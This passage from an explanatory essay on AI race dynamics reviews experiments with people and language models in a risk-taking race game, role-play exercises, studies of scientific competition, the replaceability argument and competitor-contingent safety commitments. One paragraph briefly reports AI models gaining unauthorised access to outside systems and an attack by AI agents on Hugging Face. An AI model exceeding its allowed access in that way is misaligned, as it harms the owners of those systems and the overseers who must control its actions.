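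A second regression, which the researchers had planned in advance to test the role of risk preferences, allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Its coefficient is only 0.282, which narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). An effect of that size would raise the same player's chance from 50% to 57%. So part of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players were reckless anyway. But two players may also have become alike because they copied each other in earlier rounds.

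The result about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was barely significant (p = 0.048) and is not significant if the regression omits players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore only modestly supports the theoretical worry that those who fall behind will gamble.

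Individual moves were also hard to predict. Pham's team trained a classifier on the human data, giving it each player's last move, the opponent's last move, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. It achieved a balanced accuracy of 54%, where guessing would score 50%.

These results are a limited guide to how a company would behave. The players were pairs of anonymous strangers competing for £2, with no boards, lawyers or reputations, and they would probably never meet again. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, so the results also don't show whether a shared catastrophe would make rivals stop.

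### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include both researchers from the human experiment, gave the same game to language models. In the two-player races, each of seven models played against a copy of itself. The table gives the share of Unsafe moves in the first five rounds and the information that best predicted each player's later moves.

| Player | Unsafe moves | Best predictor of the next move |
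|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last move |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% | Maximum risk for two, opponent's last move for one |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but it behaves quite differently from people. The opponent's last move carries 48% of the weight in the classifier for people and 7% in the classifier for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, whereas people's choices differed little between the two.

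People also played in much more varied ways than Claude Opus 5. The researchers grouped all the races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. Human players produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two. A developer that asks a language model to play a rival's chief executive may therefore see far too narrow a range of reactions.

For the models that took this test, a sentence in the prompt describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. The measured risk preferences of the human players made almost no difference to their moves.

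The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its moves, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as rivals were added. But there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and adding players also changed the payoffs, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of an extra competitor.

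With no instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its moves when leading and 33% when last. With a risk-seeking instruction, the rates were 63% when leading and 50% when last. A player that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to end up in front, so the higher rate when leading doesn't show that being ahead made the model choose Unsafe more often.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The published comprehension test covers only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't among the seven. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and got the expected payoff right 17% of the time. When the researchers retold the game as different stories, Qwen's share of Unsafe moves ranged from zero to about a third. Larger models may do better, but a move that looks strategic doesn't prove that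 a model followed the race.

If executives ask language models for strategic advice, the experiment suggests that the advice would depend on which model they asked and how they described the situation, though playing a game isn't the same as advising a company. Telling a model to think like a ruthless competitor may produce advice that reflects little more than that instruction. It would be safer to ask several models, in several wordings, without assigning them a character, and to check any arithmetic separately. If two rival developers consult the same model, they may make the same mistake at the same time.

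### Role-playing companies and governments

A game with only two options leaves out most of what a rival could do. Players have many more options in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play exercise about the race to very advanced AI. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, they choose what to research and which policies to pursue before learning what the others have chosen, and they can keep some actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

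The company teams usually ended up racing. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority among themselves. Theft of model weights and research secrets was among the most common events. Companies tended to side with their own country's government, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

In the games, teams usually cooperated only when a government stepped in, for example by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it. They often deceived each other even after agreeing to slow down. Yet games that ended well almost always involved coordination between competitors. Several teams also tended to reach the most advanced level of AI at about the same time.

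Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence. Three of the four authors helped design the game, ran the sessions and decided the outcomes of players' actions, so their expectations shaped the stories they later described. The team had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They report what happened "often" or "generally", mostly without counts.

The players weren't typical either. Many came from groups already interested in AI risk, and at least 39 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to. About half the games took place in Britain, and none of the in-person games were in China. The facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents from different parties, and it is presumably harder to guess how the head of a Chinese AI company would behave.

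Role-play is better for listing what a rival might do than for estimating how likely each move is. Before announcing a delay, a developer could have some of its staff play the rival for an afternoon. If they choose to hire away the developer's safety researchers or complain to the government, the developer learns of a possible reaction that a table giving the rival only two choices would have left out.

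### What scientists do when they expect a rival

Structural biology provides better evidence about professionals. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which scores the quality of each structure objectively. Being first brings more credit, and teams usually can't see how far their rivals have got.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how often other researchers would cite the work. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th. Roughly 10% of the more promising projects ended up in a race between teams, compared with 6% of the less promising ones. Scientists also finished the more promising projects about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

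Quality might be lower for promising proteins because they are harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that aim to map as many proteins as possible and care less about publishing first. If difficulty explained everything, quality should fall just as much in these groups as projects become more promising, but it fell less. The difference gives their preferred estimate of the effect of competition, 0.4 standard deviations of quality and just over four months. They consider this conservative because the public groups may also care a little about publishing first.

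Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They randomly assigned each one to imagine a project that a rival team was either almost certain or very unlikely to be working on too. Those who imagined a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and planned somewhat fewer quality checks. This is good evidence that merely believing in a rival makes scientists plan to hurry, though they may not act as they say they would.

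The study estimates that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971 improving structures that others had rushed. Later work recovered most of the lost quality. An AI developer can often fix a rushed model the same way, but it can't undo a catastrophe.

Scientists hurried most on the work they thought most valuable. If AI developers behave similarly, a rival's care with a minor product is weak evidence of how careful it will be with its flagship model.

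### Forecasting one named rival

A forecast is easier to use, and to check afterwards, if it concerns one company and one decision. For example, a developer could ask, "If we delay our release until June, will B release its next model before then?" Everyone can see the answer in June, whereas a question like "Is B a responsible company?" is too vague.

The developer can start with how often B, or a company in a similar position, has waited in comparable cases. It can then adjust that figure for B's position, last moves, stated policy and financing. For each piece of evidence, it estimates how many times as likely that evidence would be if B were going to wait than if B weren't, and multiplies the odds that B will wait by that number.

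Here is an invented example for developer A, which wants to know whether B will match a three-month delay:

| Evidence | Multiplier | Chance that B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Companies waited in 3 of 10 comparable cases | (start) | 30% |
| Position: B is slightly behind, and its next model could take the lead | 0.8 | 26% |
| Last moves: B delayed its previous release to fix a safety problem | 2 | 41% |
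| Stated policy: B promises to test as long as its rivals do, but nobody checks | 1.2 | 45% |
| Financing: B is raising money on the promise of a spring release | 0.5 | 29% |

In the trust dilemma with a threshold of one-third, A would narrowly decide against waiting. If the multiplier for financing were 0.7, the chance would be 37% and A would wait. A's choice therefore depends on how badly B needs the spring release, and A should find out more about that before debating anything else. The method treats the pieces of evidence as independent, which they often aren't. For instance, if B delayed its last release because it had plenty of cash, its last moves and its financing are partly the same evidence.

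To judge B's position, A should compare public scores and also consider how close B is to its next major model. The evidence that competitors who are behind take more risks is too weak to justify a large change to A's prediction of how B will react.

People in the race experiment responded more clearly to their opponent's last move than to the size of the risk. B's most informative moves are those that required a sacrifice, such as missing a launch date, and those B made after another company had slowed down. A press release is less informative because it requires almost no sacrifice.

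**Stated policy.** A should read the conditions on B's promises and ask who would notice if B broke one of those promises. The company teams in *Intelligence Rising* show how easily what a company says about safety can differ from what it does, though they were only playing companies. A policy that B has followed to its own disadvantage deserves a much larger multiplier than one it has never had to use.

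None of these studies tested the effect of financing, so what follows is based only on incentives. A can ask how long B's cash would last, whether B's contracts set a delivery date, and whether its investors are waiting for a particular model. A company with two years of cash can wait more easily than one with four months of cash.

A should then make a second forecast of what B will do if A releases on time. If the two forecasts are the same, A has no reason to think its choice affects B's. If A writes both down with a date, it can see later whether its forecasts about B tend to be too gloomy or too hopeful.

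### Where forecasts go wrong

A developer that expects a rival to cut corners can cause the rival to do so. Suppose developer A expects developer B to cut its testing, so A cuts its own first. B sees this and follows. A concludes that it was right about B, although B might have kept testing if A had. The race experiment suggests that this can happen, since Unsafe moves tended to follow Unsafe moves. A can guard against this mistake by counting how many of B's rushed releases came just after one of A's.

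People also tend to exaggerate what they stand to lose. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work. According to iSchools, they were nearly 20% less likely to get it into a top journal. iSchools also reports on a survey of 877 structural biologists, who on average put their chance of being beaten at 27% and significantly overestimated both that chance and the harm it would do. AI developers may lose more when they come second, but they have the same reasons to exaggerate, and few have measured what they actually lost.

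A rival's speed also doesn't prove that it was careless. The public groups in Hill and Stein's study released their structures more than a year sooner than other laboratories on average, partly because they rarely stopped to write a paper, and their work on the most promising proteins was better. If B releases a model early, A should find out which steps B skipped before concluding that B skipped testing.

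A may also assume that B sees the same dangers it does. The players in the race experiment reacted about the same way to a maximum risk of 90% as to one of 60%, though the difference should have changed their plans completely. If A expects B to slow down because the risk has risen, A should look for signs that B has noticed the increase.

Developers can also be too hopeful about rivals. People chose Unsafe more than half the time even when the maximum risk was 60% or 90% and two careful players would have done far better than two reckless ones. If A acts carefully, B may be more likely to do the same, but A shouldn't assume that B will.

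## Estimating what one developer's restraint would change

A developer can forecast its rivals well and still not know how much difference its own choice makes. Many people who build AI while fearing it answer that if they stop, someone less careful will do it. This is a form of the *replaceability argument*, which people also use about jobs and arms sales.

In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) describes the consequences of a decision as the difference between what happens if someone makes it and what would have happened otherwise. This difference is the decision's *counterfactual effect*. If a developer cancels a model and a rival releases an equally dangerous one the next day, the cancellation has almost no counterfactual effect on the danger.

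But "someone less careful will do it" bundles several claims together, and a developer can be right about some and wrong about others:

- Rivals would reach the same capability anyway.
- They would reach it about as soon.
- They would be less careful with it.
- A place at the frontier brings useful safety research or influence that the developer couldn't get elsewhere.

People who make the argument often also assume that their own presence doesn't make their rivals hurry. That assumption can reverse the conclusion.

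### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Developers A, B and C are equally likely to be the first to build a very powerful AI system, and only the first system can cause a disaster. The risk is 5% if A is first, 10% if B is and 20% if C is, so the total risk is the average, 11.7%. If A leaves, and B and C are then equally likely to be first, the total risk rises to 15%, so A lowers the risk by staying.

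Now suppose B and C cut their testing to keep up with A, which raises the risk from each by half, to 15% and 30%. The total risk with A in the race is then 16.7%, and A should leave, even though it is still by far the safest of the three. The world is safer without A if A's presence raises its rivals' risks by more than one third.

The break-even point moves a lot when other assumptions change. This table's estimates of the risks from staying leave out any effect on B and C.

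| What changes | Total risk if A stays | Total risk if A leaves | Break-even rise in B's and C's risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.7% | 15% | 33% |
| C takes over A's whole chance of being first | 11.7% | 16.7% | 50% |
| B takes over A's whole chance of being first | 11.7% | 13.3% | 17% |
| A has only a 10% chance of being first | 14% | 15% | 7% |
| The risk from A is really 10% | 13.3% | 15% | 17% |
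| The risk from A is really 15% | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| After leaving, A does outside safety work that cuts B's and C's risks by a tenth | 11.7% | 13.5% | 18% |

If B and C would split A's chance of being first in proportion to their own chances were A absent, the break-even rise is *q*(1 − *s*/*R*)/(1 − *q*), where *q* is A's chance of being first, *s* is the risk from A and *R* is the average risk from its rivals without A. A safer developer that is unlikely to be first reduces the overall risk only slightly by competing, so even a small rise in its rivals' risk is enough to make its presence harmful.

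A might also make its rivals safer, for example by publishing research they use. If A's presence raised their risks by half but its research then cut them by a quarter, the total would be 12.9%, and A should stay.

As in the earlier models, the answer changes if a system can do serious harm without being first. If each developer's system could cause a disaster independently, the total risk would be 31.6% with A and 28% without it. A careful developer then adds risk just by taking part. To justify staying, it would have to reduce the risk from its rivals by about 14%.

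### Why developers say they take part

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that researchers can't make much progress on them without access to such systems. It has also said that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

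Anthropic accepted that it could speed up the race. It said it didn't want to accelerate progress in capabilities and generally didn't publish capabilities research. It also said it had at first kept its Claude model, trained in 2022, for research.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent company safety policies and now works at Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 that if Anthropic paused alone to raise an alarm, it would look deluded, while some rivals not far behind would see an opportunity and probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He also finds that regulators can much more easily require a precaution that companies already take, so a company that takes one may help make it law. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in future, but he doubts that anyone can specify in advance when it would be wise.

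The point about a draw supports staying near the front only if the leader eventually proposes one. A developer could put off proposing a draw forever, because it would always have slightly more influence after the next model.

### The resignations of 2026

Two researchers left Anthropic in 2026 and publicly criticised the race. Joe Benton, who worked on safety, left at the end of August. Jacob Coxon, who resigned on 8 September, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

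Coxon thought Anthropic understood the stakes and used the replaceability argument to justify going ahead. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote of his colleagues that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called joining such a race a hubristic gamble that nobody should launch from a private company.

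In the rest of his thread, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ printed in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon argued that rushing to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, should require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. He was hopeful about agreements between American developers. He asked researchers whether they should keep working and tell themselves that it was happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

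Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he gave up money to say this. But Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried about what it would do as the pressure grew, and about people using excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify speed. So his account is better evidence of how people at Anthropic reason than of how careful the company is.

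Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes safety researchers who feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will take their place if their companies stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He believes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He decided to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems, because he thinks restraint is unlikely while nobody outside the companies can see what they are doing.

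Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger of AI. According to International Business Times Australia, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He and Coxon disagreed mainly about whether the danger was a reason to leave.

### Would rivals arrive as soon?

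The top developers were nearly level in 2026, so if one had cancelled a model, another would probably have produced a similar one within months. The claim that rivals would build the same thing anyway is strongest for capabilities that several developers are close to, and weaker for a new kind of system that only one knows how to build.

Measured lags can also make restraint look less useful than it is, because they show how quickly rivals catch up with a model they can see, test and sometimes learn from directly. Suppose B matches A's new model four months after its release, but would have needed ten months without an example to follow. If A kept the model and its methods secret, it would delay B by six months, but an observer who looked only at the four-month lag could miss this.

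In a few clear cases, one developer's release has hurried a rival's. Weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and Google announced its own chatbot the following February. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. These cases don't show how much earlier the next generation of models arrived, since a company can release a finished model sooner without doing its research any faster.

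Business Standard reports that Dario Amodei thinks AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mostly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. If he is right, much of the acceleration would continue without any one developer.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives some idea of how much an entrant might matter. In its simplest case, with µ and enmity both at 1, going from two teams to three raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 67%. This rise of one third is exactly the break-even point in the worked example. Going from eight teams to nine raises the probability by less than 2%, well below the break-even rise of about 8% for nine equally likely developers and an entrant a third as risky as the others. On these assumptions, a careful developer does more good than harm by joining a crowded race, but has no net effect by joining a race of two.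 The comparison is rough because the two calculations involve very different levels of risk.

A developer that leaves also has to consider where its staff and chips would go. Todd criticises the simple analysis of replaceability for comparing a person only with their direct replacement, since the replacement leaves another job that someone else then fills, and so on. If A closed and its researchers all joined C, C would become more likely to win, but the result could be very different if they joined METR. A can influence where its staff and chips go, for example by winding down slowly or by turning itself into a safety research institute.

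### Would they be less careful?

Coxon saw a difference between the two companies he had worked for. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply internalised the stakes. But in the worked example, A needs to know how much the risks differ, and the public record is a poor guide to that.

Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports that by September Anthropic had found four cases of its own models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. Benton considers the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face more severe than anything at Anthropic, but thinks the difference is partly luck. Incident counts aren't a reliable way to compare the companies either, because a company that looks harder finds more incidents, and Anthropic expanded its review to about 481 million transcripts.

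Rivals can also be more careful than a developer expects. OpenAI delayed parts of its work on the Astra model to strengthen safeguards. A developer that still assumed OpenAI would never slow down would overestimate the damage its own leaving would do.

If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, as Hubinger's reply implies, the difference between developers may shrink just when the stakes are highest. With risks of 45%, 50% and 55% for A, B and C, the total would be 50% if A stayed and 52.5% if it left. A's staying would then stop lowering the total if it raised B's and C's risks by only about 7%. High risk supports the replaceability argument only if the safest developer would be much safer than the others.

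A developer can also become less careful. If it drops a precaution whenever a rival does, it may end up taking the same risks as the company it was supposed to replace.

### What does a place at the frontier buy?

Karnofsky's best example of useful safety work is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. He believes the company's safety policy made it much harder to get help with chemical and biological weapons from its models than it would otherwise have been, but he is unsure whether this was worth all the effort. The defence mainly makes Anthropic's own models safer, so it isn't a reason for the company to exist unless other developers copy the methods or laws come to require them.

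The evidence for influence became stronger in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down when safety measures couldn't keep pace. According to Business Standard, he also proposed giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported him. The head of a minor company probably wouldn't have gotten that response in a few days.

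But Coxon's resignation came four days before Amodei's essay, and a summer of alarming incidents came before both. Other companies may have agreed because of those events. Altman said OpenAI had already been discussing the issue at length. Letting in evaluators is also a smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so this doesn't show that Amodei could persuade rivals to make a large one.

A fair estimate compares working at the frontier with the developer's best alternative. Outside organisations can study released models, investigate incidents and advise governments, though they can't do every experiment on unreleased models. If a developer says it needs to be at the frontier for its research, it should be able to name studies it could only have done there.

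### Does being replaceable excuse an act?

Many people feel that "someone else would do it anyway" isn't a good enough excuse, even when it is true. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover pointed out that a hired killer could say the same.

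As a consequentialist, Glover judged acts by their results, so he couldn't simply reject the excuse. He first considered asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he answered that a full description of the act has to mention that someone equally qualified would step in if the person declined. Asking what would happen if everyone took the job in those circumstances then gives much the same answer as asking about one person. If the test ignores how others will react, it can lead to terrible choices, such as disarming alone next to an aggressive neighbour.

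Glover thought side effects were a more promising reason to refuse. A scientist who turns down the job can do something useful instead, which the next candidate might not have done. By refusing on principle, he may also make the work less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A developer that races while calling for a slowdown is open to that charge of hypocrisy. Glover added that side effects can also favour taking the job, for example if the scientist has no influence, no other work and a large family to support.

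Some side effects grow, and Glover called these *spirals*. If fewer people vote for a small party, others see less point in voting for it, and it loses still more votes. The resignations of 2026 may have started a small spiral. Benton had already planned to write about his departure, and he says that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away. Anthropic could presumably replace Coxon as a researcher, but his posts had more than 100 million views, and almost none of this would have happened if he had left quietly.

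Glover also considered harms too small to notice. In his example, 100 hungry bandits each steal a villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate and claims to have hurt nobody, since nobody can notice the loss of one bean. The villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, and called this the principle of divisibility. By the same reasoning, if ten developers each bring a dangerous system forward by a few days, each is responsible for a share of the month that safety researchers lose, even if a few days seem too few to matter.

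The principle doesn't cover the cases Kagan (2011) describes, in which the result is bad if enough people act, yet no individual act seems to make any difference, whatever the others do. Part of the answer is that people rarely know for certain that their own act will make no difference. If a developer has a 5% chance of being the one whose entry sets off a much faster race, it should count 5% of the harm from that race against entering.

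Others object to judging the act by its counterfactual effect at all. Tony Blair said in 2002 that if Britain stopped supplying certain arms, someone else would supply them. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* replies that even a theory based on consequences can't justify this kind of argument. That is true if an act's consequences are whatever it causes, since British weapons would still kill people, but not if its consequences are the difference it makes, which is how Todd defines them.

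Glover discussed a related view that he named after the writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn: the lie may come into the world, but not through me. He worried that people who follow it put their own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. He also thought we can admire someone's character without thinking they made the right choice. Still, he believed open refusals do some good, writing that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

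MacAskill (2014) argues in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* that every moral theory should count making a difference as one important consideration. He also considers objections based on harm and integrity. A person can accept his claim and still think it is worse to build a dangerous system than to fail to stop someone else from building it.

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill and Todd founded, later became more cautious about the replaceability argument. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it warned that nobody should be confident that their impact is small without first doing a detailed analysis, and added that people who are a good fit for a job probably aren't easy to replace. A frontier developer that claims its talent is exceptional can hardly also claim that its departure would change nothing.

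### The unilateralist's curse

Several well-meaning developers can be more dangerous together than any of them would be alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic member determines whether that step is taken.

Suppose five developers could each release a system that is in fact unsafe. Each studies it separately and has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 67%. With nine developers it is 87%.

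Developers that rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the figure closer to 20%.

The curse also shows why replaceability is often a matter of degree. If one of the five developers holds back, there is a 59% chance that at least one of the other four releases the system. A developer that was about to release it therefore can't assume that another will, because holding back creates a 41% chance that nobody does.

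Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that members of such a group share their evidence or defer to a collective judgement. In the example, if the five developers acted only when at least three of them judged the system safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 67% to 6%. If the developers can't talk to each other, each can demand stronger evidence before acting alone. To bring the group's chance of a mistake down to 20%, each developer would have to reduce its own to about 4%.

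When a developer is about to take a step that its peers could have taken and didn't, it should ask why they didn't. They may lack the money or the idea, in which case the developer can learn little from their inaction. But they may have looked at similar evidence and decided that the step was too dangerous. Such caution will sometimes delay a safe system, however.

### Checking a self-serving estimate

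Every developer in the worked example might believe it is A. If each puts its own risk at 5% and its rivals' at 15%, all three will stay, though at most one can be the safest. If the real risk is 15% for all three, none is making the race safer, and any pressure they put on each other makes it more dangerous. The people making these estimates also have salaries, shares and friendships that depend on the answer.

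A developer can ask outside reviewers to estimate the risks. These reviewers shouldn't own its shares or depend on its contracts, and they need to see how it handles incidents as well as what it promises in its policies. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could do some of this. Reviewers could also compare several companies' safety practices with the names removed, though some companies would be easy to recognise. They should also review the estimate of how rivals would react, since the rivals' reaction can matter more than whether the developer is careful.

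Before a release, the developer can write down when it expects each rival to match the model, whether any will bring a launch forward, and which of the developer's safety methods they will adopt within a year. If it repeatedly predicts that rivals won't react and they react within weeks, it has been underestimating its effect on them.

The developer should also decide what evidence would make it leave the frontier. It might set conditions such as these:

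- Reviewers find that the risk from its systems is no lower than the average for its rivals.
- Two rivals in a row shorten their testing because of its releases.
- In two years, no other developer adopts any of its important safety methods.
- Most of its useful safety research turns out to be possible on models that others have already released.

One of these alone might not be enough, and the developer may have good reasons to revise the list. But it should write the list while it still expects to pass, and show it to people who can tell whether it has passed. If its leaders can't think of any evidence that would change their minds, they have decided to stay without estimating what their restraint would change, and are using the replaceability argument to explain that decision.

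## Writing commitments that depend on competitors

A developer that keeps competing can still promise to take precautions, such as not releasing a model that could help people make biological weapons until it has safeguards against that use. The hard part is deciding whether and how the promise should change if a rival releases a similar model without safeguards.

An *unconditional promise* binds the developer whatever its rivals do. A promise with an *escape clause* binds the developer unless a rival takes an action specified in the promise. A *matching promise*, or competitor-contingent commitment, binds the developer only if its rivals take comparable precautions.

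### What happens when nobody can tell

If developers could see exactly what their rivals were doing, an escape clause and a matching promise would have the same effect. Under either one, a developer would hold back if its rival was careful and race if its rival was careless. The two differ when the evidence about the rival is unclear, because an escape clause then requires the developer to keep holding back, while a matching promise leaves it free to race.

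Take the trust dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose A learns something about B's choice before making its own, but the evidence is clear only 40% of the time and useless otherwise. A's average payoff is then:

| A's promise | B holds back half the time | B holds back one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Escape clause | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Matching | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| None (A always races) | 2.0 | 1.4 |

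The escape clause is better than the matching promise if B is more than one-third likely to hold back. The threshold is the same as before because the two promises differ only when A has to guess B's choice.

Promises can also change what B does. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional promise from A gives B no reason to hold back, because B gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. Suppose A makes a conditional promise, B believes it, and the evidence of B's choice is clear with probability *c*. Under an escape clause, B gets 3 by holding back and 4 − 2*c* by racing, so it holds back if *c* is above 50%. Under a matching promise, B gets 3*c* by holding back, because A races whenever it can't see B's restraint. B gets 2 by racing, so it holds back if *c* is above 67%.

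In the trust dilemma, B holds back under an escape clause even if *c* is zero, but holds back under a matching promise only if *c* is above 20%. A matching promise is therefore worse at persuading a rival to be careful, though it protects A better against a careless rival.

### Why the starting point matters

Suppose two developers rate their safeguards from 0 to 5, and each promises to match the other's level. They keep their promises perfectly whether both start at 4 and stay there or both start at 2 and stay there, so we can infer little about how safe they are from the promise alone.

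If A starts at 4 and B at 2, the result depends on who adjusts first. Both end up at 4 if B does and at 2 if A does. Other rules give different results:

| Rule | Both start at 4 | A starts at 4, B at 2 | Both start at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the rival | 4 | 4 or 2 | 2 |
| Match only upwards | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Match only downwards | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Match, but never go below 3 | 4 | 4 or 3 | 3 |

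An escape clause that lets a developer drop all the way to its rival's level is equivalent to the third rule. Only the rule in the last row, which sets a floor, leads two careless developers to improve. Without a floor, they improve only if one of them adds a precaution before any rival has.

Matching also goes wrong if developers underestimate each other's safeguards, which is easy to do because many of them are invisible from outside. If both start at 4 and each thinks the other's level is 10% lower than it is, they drop to 3.6, then 3.24, and after ten rounds they are at about 1.4, even though neither wanted to cut its safeguards. They would have stopped at 3 with the floor, and stayed at 4 if they had matched only upwards.

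### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was built on if-then commitments, under which a model that reached a certain level of capability would need stricter safeguards. Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, the company would have to consult governments.

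Version 2, from October 2024, had a much broader clause, which was no longer just for emergencies and could be triggered by an ordinary competitor. If another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

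Anthropic's main public commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment and added an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, now has two sets of safeguards. Anthropic plans to put one set in place whatever other developers do. It recommends the more ambitious set to the whole industry but won't commit to following it alone. The company explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet.

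The company also says its previous policy required acceptable risk from its own models regardless of what other developers did. This leaves out the escape clause in version 2, under which Anthropic might have lowered its strict safeguards because of a rival. The new policy has looser safeguards, which Anthropic might raise depending on what a rival does.

### What Appendix A requires

The two promises to delay in Appendix A apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. One of the two ways to meet this threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.

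The other is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. That means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms normally each triple in a year, their combined gain is ninefold, and at the doubled rate it would be 81-fold.

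Appendix A then covers three scenarios:

| Condition | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
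| It has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable frontier model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge | Yes, as needed, until it does |
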